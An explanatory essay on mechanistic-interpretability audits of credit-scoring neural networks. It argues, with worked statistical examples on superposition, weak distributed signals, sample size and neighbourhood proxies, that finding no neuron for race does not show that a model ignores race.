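# Why finding no neuron for a protected attribute does not show that a model ignores it

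## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders in the United States to refuse a loan because of an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, because the applicant receives income from public assistance, or because the applicant has used consumer-credit rights in good faith (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau [CFPB], 2026). A *protected attribute* is a characteristic that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. Lenders have used statistical models to make credit decisions for decades. Some of the newer models are neural networks, whose code does not reveal how they reach a result. Auditors can now check these networks in a new way, by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of what such networks compute internally, to look for the attribute inside them.

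A lender uses a neural network to score loan applications. The network receives income, debts, repayment history, postcode and a short letter from the applicant, but not the applicant's race. An auditor runs a set of test applications, labelled by race, through the network, records how every neuron responds, and finds no neuron that tracks race. The auditor then reports that the model ignores race.

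The credit-score company FICO describes a similar practice on its page *Fighting Bias*. It builds a network in which each internal node combines at most two inputs, so that a person can read what the node does. The company then compares each node's responses for two groups of people. If the distributions differ, it retrains the network without allowing that pair of inputs to be combined in a node, and it repeats the process until no node shows a difference. The page concludes that "The final model is an unbiased model," although each check examines only one node. FICO has continued to work on readable networks for credit risk. *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (Zoldi and Nalborski, 2025) describes a design in which only three or four nodes can respond to any one applicant, so that the lender can state the reasons for its decision.

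### The parts of a network and the tools for inspecting them

A *neuron* is a small calculation that multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and outputs a single number. Neurons are arranged in *layers*. The first layer takes the application as input, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the score. The *activations* of a layer are the numbers it computes for a given input, so a layer of 1,000 neurons represents each applicant as a list of 1,000 numbers, $h = (h_1, \dots, h_{1000})$.

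A neuron in a large language model also has an output. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, write the output of one block of neurons as $\sum_j a_j(x)\,v_j$. Neuron $j$ has a fixed pattern $v_j$, and its activation $a_j(x)$ on input $x$ sets how much of that pattern it adds to the running total that later layers take as input. An auditor can therefore examine what makes a neuron respond or what it passes on when it does.

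A *direction* is a weighted combination of many neurons, treated as one quantity: $w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$ A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. The layer above has 1,000 of these single-neuron directions and infinitely many others, and a neuron-by-neuron search checks none of the others.

Researchers knew that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and they developed the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) partly for that reason. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a few active features from a large dictionary. In the version that Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, set out for a financial readership, an encoder computes a longer list $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as $\hat{h}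 = W_{dec}f$. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total activity, which keeps most entries of $f$ at zero for any given input. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the original layer, and each *SAE feature* is one such direction together with a number for how strongly it is present. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls the result an approximate decomposition. This matters to an auditor because whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct belongs to no feature, so a search through the features cannot find it. From here on, a *unit* is either a neuron or an SAE feature, and a *unit-level search* tests units one at a time.

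A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from a layer's activations. It uses all of those activations at once, and if it is linear, its learned weights are a direction. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output.

To look for that connection, a researcher has to change something while the network runs and see how the output changes. *Ablation* removes or neutralises a unit or direction, for instance by setting it to zero, while *steering* adds a direction to the activations. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) compute a steering direction from pairs of mortgage applications that differ only in whether the name is typical of Black or of white Americans. They average the difference in activations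 over all pairs to get a vector $\mu$, then replace $h$ with $h + \alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, or subtract the vector to steer the other way. Roughly, ablation tests whether a signal is necessary for the network's behaviour, and steering tests whether it is sufficient to change that behaviour. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) qualifies both kinds of result as holding for the distribution of inputs used in the test.

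A *proxy* is an input the model uses that is statistically associated with the protected attribute. In the auditor's case, the postcode is an obvious candidate, and the name at the bottom of the letter or its writing style may be another.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model ignores race" can mean at least four things.

1. *No unit*: no single neuron or feature tracks race.
2. *No trace*: no method of any kind can recover race from the activations.
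3. *No effect*: race may be recoverable from the activations, but it does not affect the decisions.
4. *No gap*: decisions do not differ between racial groups.

Of the claims in the list, the auditor's search tests only "no unit", and the result depends on what "tracks" means. If it means any difference in average response between groups, then a neuron that only computes the ratio of debt to income will track race wherever debts differ by race, and hardly any credit model will pass. A stricter meaning is a response to race once financial circumstances are held equal. Tripathy and Buckmann use the stricter meaning in their search of SAE features. They regress each feature's activation on race, controlling for credit score, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county, and rank the features by the association with race that remains. That is sensible for their matched applications. On a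 lender's real customers, though, controlling for county would also remove any part of the signal that is carried by county, which may be the part the auditor was worried about. Readers of a report that says only "no neuron tracks race" can't tell which meaning the auditor tested, or how large a response would have counted.

"No trace" is far stronger, because it covers every combination of units as well as each unit alone. It means that the whole list $h$ is statistically independent of race. Each entry of the list is then independent of race too, so "no trace" implies "no unit". The converse fails, since many neurons can share a signal that is too faint to notice in any one of them. Probes are the natural test of "no trace", but they are much better at refuting it than at supporting it. A single probe that predicts race better than guessing on new examples refutes it, but a probe may fail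 because it was too simple or had too few examples to learn from.

If every route from the application to the score passes through a given layer, "no trace" at that layer also implies "no gap", because a score computed from numbers that carry no information about race cannot differ by race on average. A unit-level search falls far short of establishing "no trace".

"No effect" is a claim about whether the model uses the attribute. Testing it requires ablating or steering the internal signal and checking whether the model's decisions change. A negative result is limited here too, because if ablating one direction changes nothing, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

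An auditor can check for "no gap" by comparing approvals or prices across groups, without looking inside the model. "No effect" and "no gap" are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose debts are below 35 per cent of income, and 60 in 100 applicants from one group meet the test but only 45 in 100 from another. The rule uses no signal for race, yet the gap is 15 percentage points. Now suppose a network lowers Black applicants' scores in cities and raises them by the same amount in the countryside. With equal numbers in both places, approval rates can match exactly across groups even though race changes individual decisions. Which of these patterns is unlawful is a separate question, and the rules recently changed. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation in April 2026.

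### Why people want the search to work

Part of the attraction is practical, because lenders often do not know their applicants' race. According to a manual from the FDIC, a bank regulator, Regulation B generally bars creditors from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as self-tests. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work in or around fair-lending compliance and found that institutions generally lack data on race outside mortgages, where applicants may disclose it. Institutions instead use estimated race, a probability calculated from surname and address.

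Access is even narrower inside the firm. Many interviewees described a separation between the staff who build models and the staff who test them for discrimination, with only the testers having access to demographic data. At one institution, the builders can consult an automatic bias estimate only a limited number of times, because with enough runs they could infer the demographic information.

An auditor can search a network's neurons without knowing anything about the lender's own customers, by feeding the network invented applications or public records. The search still needs labels, because nobody can tell whether a neuron responds to race without comparing inputs of known race. FICO developed its check on public census data that record race and sex.

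The search also fits the way compliance staff already work. Black and colleagues describe reviews in which a team sorts a model's inputs one by one into green, yellow and red lists. They also describe "drop-one" analysis, in which the team removes a single input, retrains the model and checks how the disparity changes. Examining neurons one by one applies the same routine inside the model. It may also have the same weakness, since several of the practitioners doubted that drop-one analysis still works on complex models, and one engineer dismissed it as "old school".

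The search also appeals because it seems to reveal causes. When approval rates differ between groups, people tend to argue about why. One lender in the interviews treats a model as low-risk if its predictions do not widen the historical difference in default rates between groups, and a critic can reply that the history is the problem. Looking inside the network seems to offer a way to settle the argument, by showing what the model responds to. Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, make this case to the financial industry. They propose flagging loan documents in which features linked to biased language make up too large a share of the active features, and they expect such tools to help meet regulators' demands for explanation.

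Reading a neuron's activation is a form of observation, and Tatsat and Shater classify it that way, separately from methods that intervene. If a neuron's activation rises when the applicant is Black, that shows an association between an input and a value inside the model. This is the same kind of evidence as an association between race and approval, but measured earlier in the model's computation. It becomes evidence about causes once someone changes the activation and the decision changes with it.

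Searching for a neuron is still worthwhile, because some attributes do have identifiable units. Hu and colleagues identify single neurons in three open language models whose output patterns align with words for particular racial or ethnic groups. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) attributes individual stereotyped associations to a few neurons each, and *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) maps such neurons across languages. An auditor who finds such a unit learns a lot with little work. The unit refutes "no trace", may point to the input that carries the attribute, such as a surname, and gives the auditor something specific to ablate as a first step in testing for an effect.

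Failing to find a feature for a concept does not show that the network lacks the concept, because the failure has too many possible explanations. Sharkey and colleagues report that, more often than not, no small set of SAE features matches the concept a researcher is looking for, and that the reason is unclear. The network may use different concepts from the researcher's, the text used to train the SAE may have been too narrow for the relevant features to form, or the SAE's dictionary may be too small to include them. Any of these could keep an auditor from finding a feature for race in a network that encodes it.

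## How a network can carry an attribute without a neuron for it

### Three worked examples

Suppose that 100 neurons in the lender's network each respond a little more strongly, on average, to applicants from one racial group than to applicants from another. The groups are equally large, and each neuron's two averages are 0.2 within-group standard deviations apart. An auditor who guesses people's race by checking whether one of these neurons is above or below the midpoint between its averages will be right 54 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. Hardly anyone would call this a neuron for race, since its AUC is only 0.56. The AUC is the probability that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation.

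Adding the 100 neurons together widens the gap between the group averages to 100 × 0.2 = 20. If the neurons vary independently, high values in some offset low values in others, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √100 = 10. The group averages are then 20/10 = 2 standard deviations apart, and guessing the group from the sum is right 84 per cent of the time. In general, if $m$ independent neurons each shift by $d$ standard deviations, their sum shifts by $d\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations, and the accuracy is $\Phi(d\sqrt{m}/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal bell curve lying below $x$. If the same signal is spread over 10,000 neurons, each shifts by only 0.02 standard deviations, so guessing from one neuron is right 50.4 per cent of the time, while guessing from the sum is still right 84 per cent of the time.

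If the 100 neurons are not independent, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the accuracy of the sum drops to 62 per cent when they all shift the same way, because the variation they share does not average out. If 50 shift up and 50 shift down, subtracting one half from the other removes the shared variation, and the accuracy is 85 per cent, slightly better than with no correlation.

Two neurons are enough to carry the attribute if subtracting one from the other cancels everything else. Let $a$ be 1 for applicants from one group and 0 for the rest, and let $z$ be something unrelated to race, such as the size of the loan requested, scaled to have a standard deviation of 5. One neuron outputs $h_1 = z + a$ and another outputs $h_2 = z$. The first differs between the groups by only 0.2 standard deviations, so it classifies people with 54 per cent accuracy on its own. The second carries no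 information about race. But $h_1 - h_2 = a$, so the two together identify every applicant's group without error. In a real network the two copies of $z$ would not match perfectly, but even if they differed by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference $h_1 - h_2$ would still classify people with 84 per cent accuracy.

Statisticians call a variable like $h_2$ a suppressor, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) introduces the idea with this pair of equations. The noise can enter the two variables in unequal amounts, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the weights that cancel it for any mixture. Both papers mainly address the opposite of the auditor's mistake. The weights that recover $a$ are 1 and −1, so someone who reads a successful probe's weights as a list of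 the neurons that carry race will wrongly blame $h_2$ as much as $h_1$.

In the last example, each neuron has the same average in both groups. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and suppose the two neurons agree in sign for every applicant in one group and disagree for every applicant in the other. The attribute is then the sign of the product $h_1h_2$. Each neuron is +1 for half of each group, so neither alone carries any information about race. Every weighted sum of the two also has the same average in both groups and an AUC of exactly 0.5. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, would give both neurons a weight of zero if fitted to the whole population. An off-centre cut-off can still do better than chance, since predicting "agree" only when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1 gets three of the four combinations right. A probe with one more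 layer can separate the groups perfectly, because $|h_1 + h_2|$ is 2 for one group and 0 for the other.

This last arrangement is probably the least common of the three. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give their own example of a non-linear code in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but they expect such codes to be inefficient for networks because later layers need extra steps to decode them.

### Why information need not line up with neurons

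Each neuron works on a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so it can add up 100 of those outputs, or subtract one from another, as easily as it can copy a single one. A network that uses race therefore does not need a neuron that tracks it.

Elhage and colleagues consider a layer whose activations $h$ pass straight to a next layer with weights $W$. If we replace $h$ with $Mh$ and $W$ with $WM^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, the next layer still computes $WM^{-1}Mh = Wh$. Every applicant gets the same score, although each number in the layer has changed. In the first worked example, a rotation can turn a layer in which one number shifts by 2 standard deviations and the other 99 don't shift into one in which all 100 shift by 0.2. An auditor looking for a neuron for race would find one in the first version but not in the second, even though the two networks make identical decisions.

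The argument works for layers that only pass numbers along, such as the running total in a language model. It does not work unchanged for neurons, because each neuron applies a fixed function to its own sum, and rotating the sums first would change the result. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that neurons form a *privileged basis*, meaning that training somewhat encourages features to line up with individual neurons but does not guarantee it.

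If a neuron in the next layer holds the sum of the 100 weak neurons and little else, an auditor who searches every layer will find it. But suppose the neuron adds that sum, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, to an unrelated financial quantity with a standard deviation of 10. The groups then differ by 2/√101, or about 0.2 standard deviations, so the neuron identifies the group correctly only about 54 per cent of the time, like each of the original 100. The same can happen at every later layer, up to the score itself, where a modest gap between groups may have many causes.

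A network may also have more features to represent than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that the pigeonhole principle then rules out a separate neuron for each feature, so neurons have to respond to several. Elhage and colleagues use the term *superposition* for representing more features than there are dimensions. Superposition relies on the fact that the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be exactly at right angles.

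"Toy Models of Superposition" describes very small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, gave each its own number and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at full strength, a reading along its neighbour's direction is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 instead of zero. These false readings do little harm because rare features seldom occur together and a ReLU filters out the small readings. In this arrangement, each of the two numbers responds to at least four of the five features.

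Large language models contain *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming terms and people's names. An auditor who labels such a neuron by its most striking examples may well write "cities" and overlook the rest.

It is less clear how far this applies to race in lending. *From Approximation to Emergence* predicts that rare features will end up in superposition and that frequent ones will need cleaner directions. Hints of an applicant's ethnicity are rare in the general text that trains a language model, so they are good candidates for superposition in that kind of model. A small credit network with 1,000 neurons and a few dozen inputs has plenty of neurons, and every applicant has a race, so race is not a rare feature there. If the signal is faint and scattered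 in such a network, the likelier reason is that many ordinary inputs each carry a little of it. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

SAEs are meant to undo superposition. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against taking an inactive feature to mean that the information is absent.

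### How many people the search needs

Small shifts are also hard to detect. Say the auditor tests 10,000 neurons on 100 people from each group, and 100 of the neurons have the shift of 0.2 standard deviations. Testing each neuron at the usual 5 per cent level would flag about 500 by chance. The standard remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. The average activations of the two groups must then differ by about 4.6 standard errors for a neuron to pass, where the standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between two sample averages. The standard error here is √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14 standard deviations, so a true shift of 0.2 is about 1.4 standard errors. Each of the 100 neurons has roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of passing the test. If they vary independently, the auditor has about a 92 per cent chance of missing all of them.

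Geneticists ran into the same difficulty when they compared thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, recall the early hope of finding one responsible gene for each common disease, which gave way to the view that many genes each have a small effect. They recommend testing the whole collection at once, by asking whether it contains too many small p-values. The simplest version, which they credit to the statistician John Tukey, takes the fraction $f$ of $N$ tests that are significant at 5 per cent and computes

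$$\mathrm{HC} = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,(f - 0.05)}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}},$$

with a score of 2 or more counting as evidence that something is there. Donoho and Jin's refinement tries many significance levels instead of one. On data for two kinds of leukaemia, with 3,571 genes and only 38 patients, it found clear evidence of a difference.

It would not necessarily help the auditor. With 100 people per group, about 524 neurons would be significant, compared with 500 expected by chance, which gives a score of 1.1. With 200 per group, the score would be about 2.1. The formula also assumes uncorrelated tests, but tests on neurons in the same layer are usually correlated, so a careful auditor would shuffle the race labels many times to see what scores arise by chance. Even with a positive result, the auditor could learn that some neurons track race without being able to identify any of them. *Signal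 Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) describes locating a weak signal as much harder than detecting one.

Probes need data too. A simple kind, the mean-difference probe, weights each neuron by the difference between its two group averages in the sample. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, showed that such a classifier can do no better than guessing even when the groups are perfectly separable, because small errors in thousands of weights add up. In the auditor's case the squared true shifts add up to 100 × 0.2² = 4. The squared errors in the estimated shifts add up to about 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. Fan and Fan's formula then gives an accuracy of

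$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{2\sqrt{4 + 200}}\right) \approx 0.56.$$

The probe is correct 56 per cent of the time, while someone who knew the right weights would get 84 per cent. On 200 new people, 56 per cent is not clearly distinguishable from guessing, so a failed probe on this scale is also weak evidence that the model ignores the attribute. If the auditor knew which 100 neurons to use, the same probe with the same people would reach 79 per cent.

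With more people, the outcome depends on how many neurons share the signal. The table compares 100 neurons that each shift by 0.2 with 10,000 that each shift by 0.02. The total signal and the probe's accuracy are the same in both cases.

| People per group | Neurons flagged, if 100 shift by 0.2 | Neurons flagged, if 10,000 shift by 0.02 | Accuracy of mean-difference probe in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
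| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 46 | 0.2 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8 | 79% |

If the signal sits in 100 of 10,000 neurons, a neuron-by-neuron search with a thousand people per group will find nearly half of them, and Fan and Fan recommend using such tests to pick variables before building a classifier. If all 10,000 neurons share the signal, the search will usually find nothing at that sample size, while the probe is right two times in three. An auditor who can feed the network invented applications has little reason to stop at 200. But a larger sample doesn't help if the auditor also ignores small effects. A rule that counts only neurons with an AUC of at least 0.6 requires a shift of about 0.36, so it would miss all 100 of the weak neurons however many people the auditor tested.

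### The debate over neurons

None of this proves that real networks spread information in these ways, and researchers have argued for years over how much single neurons matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three image classifiers. They scored each unit's selectivity from 0 (the same average response to every class of image) to 1 (a response to only one class), then ablated units one at a time and measured the damage. In a network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and damage had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In one trained on small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though this pattern appeared mostly in the early layers.

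*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that another team confirmed the single-unit result but found that selectivity did seem to help when they removed many units together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls that benefit mild. Redundant copies of the same information could explain why the single-unit and group results differ. An auditor can still draw the modest conclusion that how well a unit tracks something is a poor guide to how much the network depends on that unit. Morcos and colleagues also tested only the classes that the networks had learned to name, and race is not a class that a credit model learns to name.

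Later work has been more favorable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, that make verbs agree with their subjects. They measured how strongly the model preferred "have" to "has" after an opening such as "The secretaries near the cars". They then scored every neuron's contribution and fixed all but the highest scorers at their average values. About 200 of some 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost fully, and fixing those 200 instead almost abolished it. SAE features did no better. They argue that part of the earlier pessimism arose because researchers measured the output of each block of neurons, where the network has already mixed the activations together. Measuring the activations themselves made the sets of neurons needed about 100 times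 smaller.

This is good evidence that neurons are worth examining, but the method finds a group of 200 neurons by working backwards from a known behaviour. Checking neurons one at a time to see whether any of them tracks an attribute is a different test. Still, in the same paper, steering a single neuron made the model name a state instead of its capital in most of the examples tried.

The paper's one demographic test concerns gender. The user mentions a fact about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for a Wikipedia-style information box. Arora and colleagues write the start of the reply so that the model has to fill in the user's gender. Some neurons' contributions to that answer separated the genders very well, with an AUC of 1.00 for the best "male" neuron and 0.90 for the best "female" one. The researchers call the dataset relatively contrived. Because they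 trace back from a gender that the model has been made to state, some of these neurons may help to write the word but play no part in inferring the gender. They also note that the inference doesn't happen at a fixed place in the text, which makes it hard to detect. They report no results for race or for a decision such as a loan, where the model would never have to state the attribute.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) adds to the case for neurons. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that uses a large dictionary of features to imitate a block of neurons. In 13 transcoders trained on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, many features were near-copies of single neurons. These copies typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity in late layers, but were much scarcer in early layers. They were also the features most likely to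 reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, which suggests that many of the other features are products of the training method.

The same study shows how a neuron can hold information that its strongest responses do not reveal. The researchers looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons they selected distinguished text with the phrase from text without it at an average AUC of 0.988. Yet the passage that activated each neuron most almost never contained the phrase, whereas for transcoder features it did in 75.6 per cent of cases. Someone who judged those neurons by their top examples would have missed nearly every phrase. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their wider range they responded to a mixture of things. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only strong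 responses to single words or parts of words, and they say they have no way to interpret diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

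## How a decision can follow an attribute through other variables

A network can also separate racial groups sharply when its only internal signal for race is an ordinary variable that differs between them, such as whether a person lives in a particular neighbourhood.

### One neighbourhood, two explanations

A lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. A neighbourhood called N is home to 200 of the A borrowers and 700 of the B borrowers. The default rate is 5 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B, perhaps because B families have less wealth to fall back on, which the lender does not record. Within each group, borrowers who live in N are exactly as likely to repay as those who live elsewhere.

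The lender trains a network to predict default from neighbourhood, without using group as an input. Of the 900 borrowers in N, 10 from A and 70 from B defaulted, or 8.9 per cent. Of the 1,100 elsewhere, 40 from A and 30 from B defaulted, or 6.4 per cent. The network therefore gives residents of N a higher predicted risk. If the lender rejects everyone with a predicted risk above 8 per cent, it will reject everyone in N. If new applicants resemble these borrowers, it will approve 80 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B.

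Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. When a model leaves out something that affects the outcome, the included variables associated with it pick up its effect. Here the apparent effect of living in N, in percentage points of default, is

$$0 + 5 \times (0.778 - 0.273) \approx 2.5.$$

The 0 is the true effect of living in N, the 5 is the difference in default rates between the groups, and the bracket is B's share of the borrowers in N minus B's share elsewhere.

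An auditor who searches this network will find a unit that is active for residents of N. It responds identically to A and B residents of the same neighbourhood, so the auditor accurately labels it "neighbourhood" and finds no unit for race. The unit is active for 70 per cent of B and 20 per cent of A, so an auditor who flagged every difference in group averages would flag it, but one who controlled for location would not.

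Now suppose that neighbourhood does matter, perhaps because the main employer in N is laying people off, and that group makes no further difference.

| Default rate | A in N | A elsewhere | B in N | B elsewhere | Everyone in N | Everyone elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only group matters | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Only neighbourhood matters | 8.9% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 6.4% |

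The network learns from the last two columns, which are the same in both rows, so the same training procedure will produce the same weights in either case. The auditor therefore cannot determine which row describes the world by examining the network's units. To find out, someone has to either compare default rates in N and elsewhere within each group or add group to the model as an experiment. With group added, the effect of N falls to zero if only group matters and stays at 2.5 points if only neighbourhood does.

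The difference affects whether the lender can defend the rule. If people in N are more likely to default, whatever their group, the lender is responding to a risk that comes with the place, which may or may not be a legal justification. If only group affects default, living in N helps predict default only because it indicates which group a borrower probably belongs to. The lender then turns away 200 A borrowers with a 5 per cent default rate and approves 300 B borrowers with a 10 per cent default rate.

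Leaving group out does shrink the gap in predicted risk, from 5 points to about 1.3. A model that used group would predict 5 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, while the blind model predicts 6.9 per cent for A and 8.1 per cent for B on average. The lender's cut-off then turns this small difference into a 50-point gap in approvals.

A blind model can also make errors in a group's favour. In the neighbourhood example, the approved borrowers would all get the same interest rate, although those from B default twice as often, so the lender would earn less on loans to B. Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, warn that models without race or gender can inadvertently favour certain groups. They use profit to look for discrimination in the pricing of about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform. In the example, comparing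 profits would suggest that the lender is generous to B, because the comparison includes the 300 B borrowers who got loans but not the 700 equally risky ones who did not.

### What a gap says about the activations

There may be no unit for race in this network, but it is false that its activations carry no information about race. Someone who knows only the lender's decisions can guess that everyone approved is from A and everyone rejected is from B. That is right for 800 members of A and 700 of B, or 75 per cent of the time. In general, if the groups are equally large and their approval rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, with $p_A$ the higher, the guess is right with probability

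$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_A + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_B) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A - p_B).$$

A layer that every route to the score passes through must carry at least as much information about group as the decision does. As the first section noted, a gap in decisions between groups therefore means that the layer contains some trace of group. The rule about debts in that section produces a gap of 15 points, so guessing a person's group from its decision is right 57.5 per cent of the time.

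An auditor who finds a real gap between groups but no trace of the attribute in the activations has therefore missed something. One likely reason is that the auditor tested single units instead of the whole layer. Another is that the signal was too weak to detect in the sample, since a gap of 4 points allows only 52 per cent accuracy in predicting the attribute from the decision.

Accuracy can also hide the signal when one group is much larger than the other. If 90 per cent of applicants are from A, guessing "A" for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time, and guesses based on the decisions are no more accurate. The decisions are still informative, because B makes up 28 per cent of rejected applicants and only 4 per cent of approved ones. An auditor should compare those shares, or use the AUC, which does not depend on group size.

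The auditor can easily refute "no trace" with this argument, but can't use it to tell how the gap arises. A neighbourhood unit, a race unit and a hundred weak neurons would all allow the same 75 per cent accuracy if they led to the same approvals.

### A definition of proxy use

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines when a model uses a protected attribute through a proxy. It treats the model as a program that can be split into two parts. The first part computes an intermediate result, and the second uses that result and the original inputs to produce the decision. The program has *proxy use* of race if, in at least one such split, the intermediate result is associated with race and influences the decision.

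They measure the association between an intermediate result $X$ and an attribute $Z$ as

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)},$$

where $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $Z$ is known, and $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. To measure influence, they replace one person's intermediate result with that of another person chosen at random, keep everything else fixed, and calculate the probability that the decision changes.

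In the neighbourhood example, the intermediate result is whether the applicant lives in N. Its association with group is 0.11. Its influence is 0.495, because two randomly chosen applicants differ on it 49.5 per cent of the time and each difference reverses the decision. Whether that counts as proxy use depends on the thresholds, which the definition does not specify.

The association has to run in both directions because a model can use an input that reveals race in a way that has nothing to do with race. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank serving four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. Someone who knows an applicant's postcode can guess their race. But if the bank approves people from one mostly white and one mostly Black postcode, perhaps because both are suburbs, the result it computes from the postcode is unrelated to race, so the bank is not using a proxy for race.

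Their definition also covers a bank that hides what it is doing. In another of their examples, a bank favours people from white postcodes, then evens out the figures by offering loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably decline. A lender could do the same using N. Suppose half the applicants in every group and neighbourhood are keen and half are lukewarm, and the lender approves the keen ones outside N and the lukewarm ones inside it. Approval rates are now 50 per cent for both groups, but among keen applicants they are still 80 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. The association and influence of living in N are also unchanged, at 0.11 and 0.495.

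Those two numbers don't depend on whether people in N are in fact more likely to default, so they cannot distinguish the two rows of the table. Datta and colleagues' algorithm lists the proxy uses in a model, and whoever acts as what they call the "normative judgment oracle" decides which are acceptable.

Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use can meet four reasonable requirements if it considers only which outputs a model gives for which inputs. Using race directly should count, and it should still count if the program first works out race from other inputs. Adding an input the model never uses should change nothing, and a model whose inputs are independent of race should never count as using it. Datta and colleagues therefore made their definition depend on how the program is written, which complicates applying it to a neural network. Two programs that always make the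 same decisions can differ in whether they use a proxy, much as rotating a layer can remove a race neuron without changing any applicant's score.

Their algorithm checks every expression in the program, and they proved that it finds everything that meets the definition. It recognises $x_1 + x_3$ as a possible proxy inside $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, whatever the order of the terms. But it has the same weakness as a unit-level search, because it tests expressions separately. They acknowledge that many different proxies, each with little influence, might together have a great deal.

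### Sums of harmless-looking inputs

For linear models there is a way round this. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, consider a model that adds up weighted inputs, $\hat{Y} = \beta_1X_1 + \dots + \beta_nX_n$. They allow a proxy to be any partial version of that sum,

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1.$$

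The fractions matter because half of one term plus all of another may correlate more strongly with race than either term does alone. Association is now the squared correlation between $P$ and the attribute, and influence is the variance of $P$ divided by the variance of the model's output.

Suppose the lender stops using neighbourhood and scores applicants on the sum of 25 details of their spending. The average of each detail differs by 0.2 standard deviations between two equally large groups, and within each group the details are independent of one another. Each detail then has an association of only 0.01 with group membership. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much higher than 0.05, so a lender who applied that threshold to one input at a time would keep all 25, even though their sum has an association of 0.20.

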